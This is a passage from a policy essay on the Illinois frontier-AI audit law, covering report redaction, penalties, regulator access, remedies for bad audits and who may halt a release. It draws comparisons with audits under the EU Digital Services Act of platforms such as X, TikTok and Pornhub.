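Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish the summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. A developer can postpone publication by repeatedly asking for changes to the draft, because the 30 days start only when it receives the report.

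The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information.

The developer must also keep the unredacted report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed", plus five years. Levi and colleagues read this as the period in which "the model" is deployed, but the audit covers a company, which may have many models. On a literal reading, a developer that always has a frontier model deployed could never discard a report.

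The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to publish a proper report, and breaking the safety plan. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. The Act does not specify how to count violations. If a court counted each day separately, the penalty for nineteen days without classifiers could reach $55 million.

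### Whether the state can see the full report

The law firm DLA Piper argues in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that the state may never see what the developer removed from the report, because no provision gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted version.

The Illinois legislation lets the agency and the attorney general ask for access to the audit report, but only "with redactions". It also exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers "in the possession of" either office from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to hold some of these documents. But the exemption only keeps the public from seeing copies that officials already have, and does not require a developer to provide them.

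Officials could still obtain the full report if the developer volunteered it or a court ordered the developer to produce it in a lawsuit. An employee could also tell them what it contains. The Act protects employees whose jobs involve dealing with safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation.

None of these routes is reliable. Suppose the redacted copy discloses one material deviation in "deployment controls" and blacks out the next two paragraphs. The attorney general has to decide whether to sue without knowing whether the developer left a product undefended for 19 days or filed a form late. She could challenge the redaction as unnecessary, but that is hard to argue about a passage she has not read. The developer may also be acting in good faith, since a weakness in its classifiers is a legitimate security secret.

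The Digital Services Act has a better rule for redactions. A platform may remove confidential passages from the public version of its audit report, but it must then send the complete report to the European Commission and its national regulator, with its reasons for the removals.

The main objection to copying this rule is that a state office with every frontier developer's full report would attract spies and thieves. Illinois could reduce the danger by having officials read the reports at the developer's premises, a condition it already lets developers impose on auditors. It could also give access only to officials who need it, as the Act already does for reports on models that developers use internally.

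### What non-compliance could trigger

In Illinois, a bad report has no automatic consequence. The developer can be penalized for breaking its safety plan, and the attorney general may learn of the breach from the report. But the Act does not require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations, so the next year's auditor could find the same fault.

A law could require a developer to disclose a bad audit without imposing any further consequences. Homewood and colleagues think a company might reasonably let its first review have no consequences for its models, to avoid disruption and let people learn how reviews work. Levi and colleagues similarly suggest a trial audit before the Illinois duty begins. A developer could use one in 2027 to find and fix its faults before it has to publish them. A permanent lack of consequences would be a weak arrangement, because a company that can ignore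 a finding has little reason to spend money acting on it.

A duty to remedy would require the developer to act on each recommendation or explain its refusal, which allows for the auditor being wrong. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform whose audit opinion is not fully positive has one month to adopt a report listing the measures it will take. If it rejects a recommendation, it must justify this and describe any alternative measures. Someone also has to check the repair, because the developer may choose the quickest one. Turning the classifiers back on might take an hour, while finding out why nobody noticed for 19 days that they were off could take a month.

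Notice to a regulator is more urgent. American securities law provides for it when an auditor discovers that a listed company has broken the law. If the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts and the managers fail to deal with it, the auditor reports to the board, which must inform the Securities and Exchange Commission within one business day. If the board does not, the auditor must do so. An AI law could use the same steps, with a shorter route for imminent danger, so that officials hear about a serious fault before the annual report. However, employees may say less to an auditor who might report to the government, and a low threshold would send officials too many trivial notices.

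The strongest consequence is to delay a release until the developer complies. Homewood and colleagues distinguish delay for failures in a few key areas from delay for any failure at all. Delay for any failure creates the greatest incentive to comply, but a late document could then hold up a model with better safeguards than its predecessor. Delay for failures in key areas is easier to defend, provided that the developer names the areas in advance. In Homewood and colleagues' version, however, the company could choose which findings it agrees with, so a company with a model ready to sell may reject the important ones. They also warn that developers who want to proceed may make inadequate fixes, and that frustrated employees may turn against the reviews.

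The best combination is probably to require developers to fix every material breach, have a regulator notified of the dangerous ones, and delay a release only when a safeguard that the plan requires for release is missing.

### Who should be able to stop a release

The auditor need not be the one who orders the delay. Suppose a new model will earn $30 million a week and fixing a fault will take six weeks. An auditor with the power to halt the release would cost the developer $180 million by using it, for a fee of perhaps $1 million. If the auditor can only report, a bad finding may still hurt the developer, but the damage is uncertain and depends on what others decide to do.

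With $180 million at stake, the developer has good reason to hire lawyers and rival experts, call the auditor's superiors and threaten to sue. The auditor also has more reason to keep quiet about doubts. Someone who is 60 percent sure that a test was inadequate can say so in a report, but may hesitate to stop a product launch over it. Auditors in Gujarat reported suspiciously many pollution readings just below the limit that determined whether a plant complied. An auditor with power over releases might similarly rate many faults as just short of serious enough to stop one.

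An auditor who approves a release shares responsibility for it. If the model later causes harm, the next audit has to examine a decision the auditor helped make.

It is therefore better to separate the finding from the order. The safety plan or the law could bar the release of any model without working classifiers, the auditor could report that the classifiers are not working, and the board or a regulator could enforce the rule. Some pressure on the auditor would remain, since everyone would know what the finding leads to. But the developer could ask the board or regulator for an exception, and the auditor would only have to defend its factual findings.

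### What happened when Europe published its audits

The closest evidence on how companies react to bad reports comes from the Digital Services Act. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish the results of yearly audits by auditors they choose. Most hired a Big Four accounting firm. In the first round, EY audited Google and Meta, and KPMG audited TikTok. Wikipedia used Holistic AI, a specialist AI audit firm.

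The auditors found a great deal of non-compliance. According to Compact (2026), a magazine published by KPMG's Dutch firm, the 2024 round covered 19 services, and every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. The 2025 round covered 23 services, and 19 of them received negative opinions.

So auditors will criticise companies that pay them, at least when nearly all rival auditors do too. The figures do not show how serious the failings were, because an audit covers dozens of duties and, under the Commission's rules, a negative conclusion on any one makes the whole opinion negative. When nearly every company receives a negative opinion, readers learn little about which ones are dangerous. Illinois risks the opposite problem, because "substantially complied" could cover both a year with no lapses and one with several that the auditor thought immaterial.

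The audits also cover commitments that began as voluntary. Five of the seven platforms that had signed a code of conduct on hate speech included the results in their 2025 reports, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. TikTok had not yet included them, and X did not report on each commitment separately.

X is the clearest cautionary example of how a company may respond to a bad report. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than other platforms' auditors and found against X on duties that the Commission was already investigating. X then hired a different firm, BDO. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) presents the switch as a substitute for carrying out FTI's recommendations. X may have had other reasons, but any auditor who hopes to keep a platform as a client will have noticed that X replaced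 FTI after a critical report.

Pornhub was more direct in the 2026 round, some of which was still unpublished on 1 December. It again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. A duty to respond to a finding evidently does not guarantee that the company will change its position.

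Publishing the audit reports has helped researchers. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* used them to compare how platforms let influencers disclose advertising, which would have been impossible if each company had released only a statement that it passed. But Scott and Jahangir found the documents long, legalistic and hard to understand, and Tech Policy Press built an AI search tool to help people use them. Scott and Jahangir also caution that the documents do not show whether the companies are keeping users safe.

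How the Commission uses the audits is less clear. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, for deceiving users with its blue checkmarks and failing to maintain a proper advertising repository. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) describes a decision that relied on X's internal documents and evidence from civil society groups, and it does not mention the audit. The Commission had announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports came out, so the audits did not start the case, though they may have contributed later.

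The Commission and national regulators used audit reports as background for their first survey of the dangers on large platforms, published in November 2025. The blogger fackel's *The EU's 1st Report on 'Systemic Risks' under the Digital Services Act* reproduces an announcement that lists the reports among the survey's sources. According to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*, the survey lists many failings by the platforms, then concludes that they managed their risks fairly effectively. Auditors had given most of these platforms negative opinions. Both judgements can be right, since a platform can break a rule and still manage most risks well, but a company that reads both has little reason to fear the next audit.

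### Confidentiality and disputes over redaction

The Commission did not publish its decision against X. Alaphilippe's organisation, EU DisinfoLab, requested it in early January 2026, believing that publication would help to rebut claims that the EU was censoring speech. In mid-January the US House of Representatives published it, as part of what Alaphilippe calls a crusade against European sovereignty. EU DisinfoLab then asked the Commission why it had not published the decision, and the Commission replied that doing so could make companies less willing to cooperate. Any regulator that depends on companies for information could reasonably worry about this, but withholding this decision did little to keep it secret and let a critic present it first.

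Frontier developers have stronger reasons for secrecy than social media companies, but the public rarely needs the technical details that could help an attacker or a competitor. It needs to know that a breach occurred, how serious the auditor thought it was, how long it lasted and whether the developer has fixed it. Before removing any of those facts from the report, a developer should have to show that publishing it would create a specific danger, and not just embarrassment.

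Someone then has to decide whether the danger cited for a redaction is real. Illinois leaves the first decision to the developer, which has the most to hide. The auditor knows what was removed but may want to keep the developer as a client. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a useful minimum because METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. This warns readers about a bad redaction but doesn't restore the missing text.

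Brundage and colleagues would send disputes to arbitration, or to a standard-setting body once one exists. A standing body is preferable because it could develop consistent rules and employ people cleared to read the disputed text, and because the developer would help choose an arbitrator. Until Illinois has such a body, the law could require the developer to publish all undisputed text within the 30 days, and a judge could read the rest in private, as American courts already do with trade secrets.
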